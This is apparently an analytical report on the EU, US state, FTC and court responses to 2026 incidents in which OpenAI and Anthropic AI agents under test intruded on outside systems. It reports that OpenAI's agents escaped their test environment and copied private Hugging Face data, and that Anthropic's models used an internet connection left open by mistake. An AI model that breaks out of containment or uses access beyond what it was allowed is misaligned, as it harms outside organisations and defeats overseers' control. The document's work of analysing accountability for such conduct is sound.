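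Heavier penalties could also discourage companies from looking for incidents or admitting to them. Suppose a developer discovers an intrusion nobody else has noticed. The penalty is $40 million if the developer discloses it and $200 million if outsiders find out that it was hidden. With a 10% chance of being found out, hiding the intrusion costs $20 million on average. Doubling both penalties would still leave hiding it cheaper. To make disclosure cheaper, a legislature would have to cut the penalty for prompt disclosure below $20 million or raise the penalty for concealment above $400 million.

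### The European Commission and models under test

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the European Commission before they told the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers were due to take effect on 2 August, so they had reason to start on good terms with it.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU. By early December it was assessing their replies. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The proceedings could end in a fine, but nothing obliges the Commission to pass the money on to the victims.

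It is unclear whether the Act applies to a model that a company is still testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI says the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype it never meant to release. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers such tests.

Supporters of a broader reading can point to Article 55, which covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The EU's code of practice, which both companies have signed, also covers risks during development.

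The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as something a developer does deliberately to gather data. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well, even though Hugging Face's systems were real.

The answer may depend on the model. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model intended for the public, copied some private test data from Hugging Face. Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as well as an internal test model. The Commission would have a simpler case if it focused on models already on sale at the time.

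The exemption makes sense because developers need to find out what a model can do before they sell it, and they might run fewer tests if every test carried legal risk. But the exemption is much harder to justify when a test harms people outside the laboratory. A narrower exemption could protect tests that stay contained and require companies to report any that do not.

Timing could be another obstacle. The companies already had duties under the Act when the intrusions happened, but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so the companies may argue that it cannot punish them for that period. This argument would not help OpenAI with the escape alleged to have happened on 20 September.

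### Comparing the responses

The table shows the position in early December 2026. It measures time from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

| Response | Information obtained | Time taken | Changes required | Compensation paid | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own reviews | Most of what the public knows | 9 days for Anthropic's account, 36 for OpenAI's full report | None, but both companies made changes voluntarily | None announced | Detailed, but the companies chose the scope |
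| Hugging Face's demands | Help with its investigation, but not the complete records | Demands within a week | None | None announced | Hugging Face published its own reconstruction |
| State attorneys general | A count of over 80 incidents, but otherwise mainly public material | 2 weeks to the first letter, 17 to California's lawsuit | None yet | None | A detailed complaint that no court has tested |
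| LASST's lawsuit | None known | 10 weeks | None yet | None sought | A public complaint |
| Federal Trade Commission | Unknown, after demands for documents and testimony | About 12 weeks until it confirmed the subpoenas | None yet | None | None yet |
| Senators' proposal | None known | 10 weeks | None unless it becomes law | None | Public arguments for a new law |
| European Commission | Early briefings and later written replies | Formal requests in October | None yet | None | Brief statements to the press |

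The companies' own reviews produced the fastest and fullest account, mainly because the companies already had the evidence. The lawsuits and investigations could go beyond what the companies chose to publish, but they took longer. No outsider had yet forced either company to change its tests or pay a victim.

The Commission, the FTC and the courts can still impose consequences, but the UN's scientific panel on AI can only warn. The panel published a brief on the OpenAI incident on 21 September. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans could control more capable systems.

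OpenAI announced the new safeguards before anyone had sued, but by then 15 attorneys general had written to the company, Alabama had issued its subpoena and the Commission was asking questions. The safeguards therefore may not be due to the voluntary approach alone. OpenAI said it made the changes because of the attack and the greater abilities of its next model, Astra. In late September, the same week that LASST sued, it paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns, though the lawsuit may have had nothing to do with the decision.

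Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic does not settle the matter either, because their incidents differed. OpenAI reported far more of them, and its agents broke out of their test environment, whereas Anthropic's models used an internet connection that was open by mistake. California has sued only OpenAI, possibly because of these differences rather than because Anthropic found and reported its own incidents. The FTC and the Commission are investigating or questioning both companies.

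A comparison made after five months also favours the fastest approach. Hugging Face could make its demands in a few days, but a court may need years to decide whether OpenAI's tests were a public nuisance. If California wins, the court could order changes that OpenAI would never have accepted in talks with Hugging Face. If the state loses, other developers may conclude that they have little to fear from similar lawsuits.
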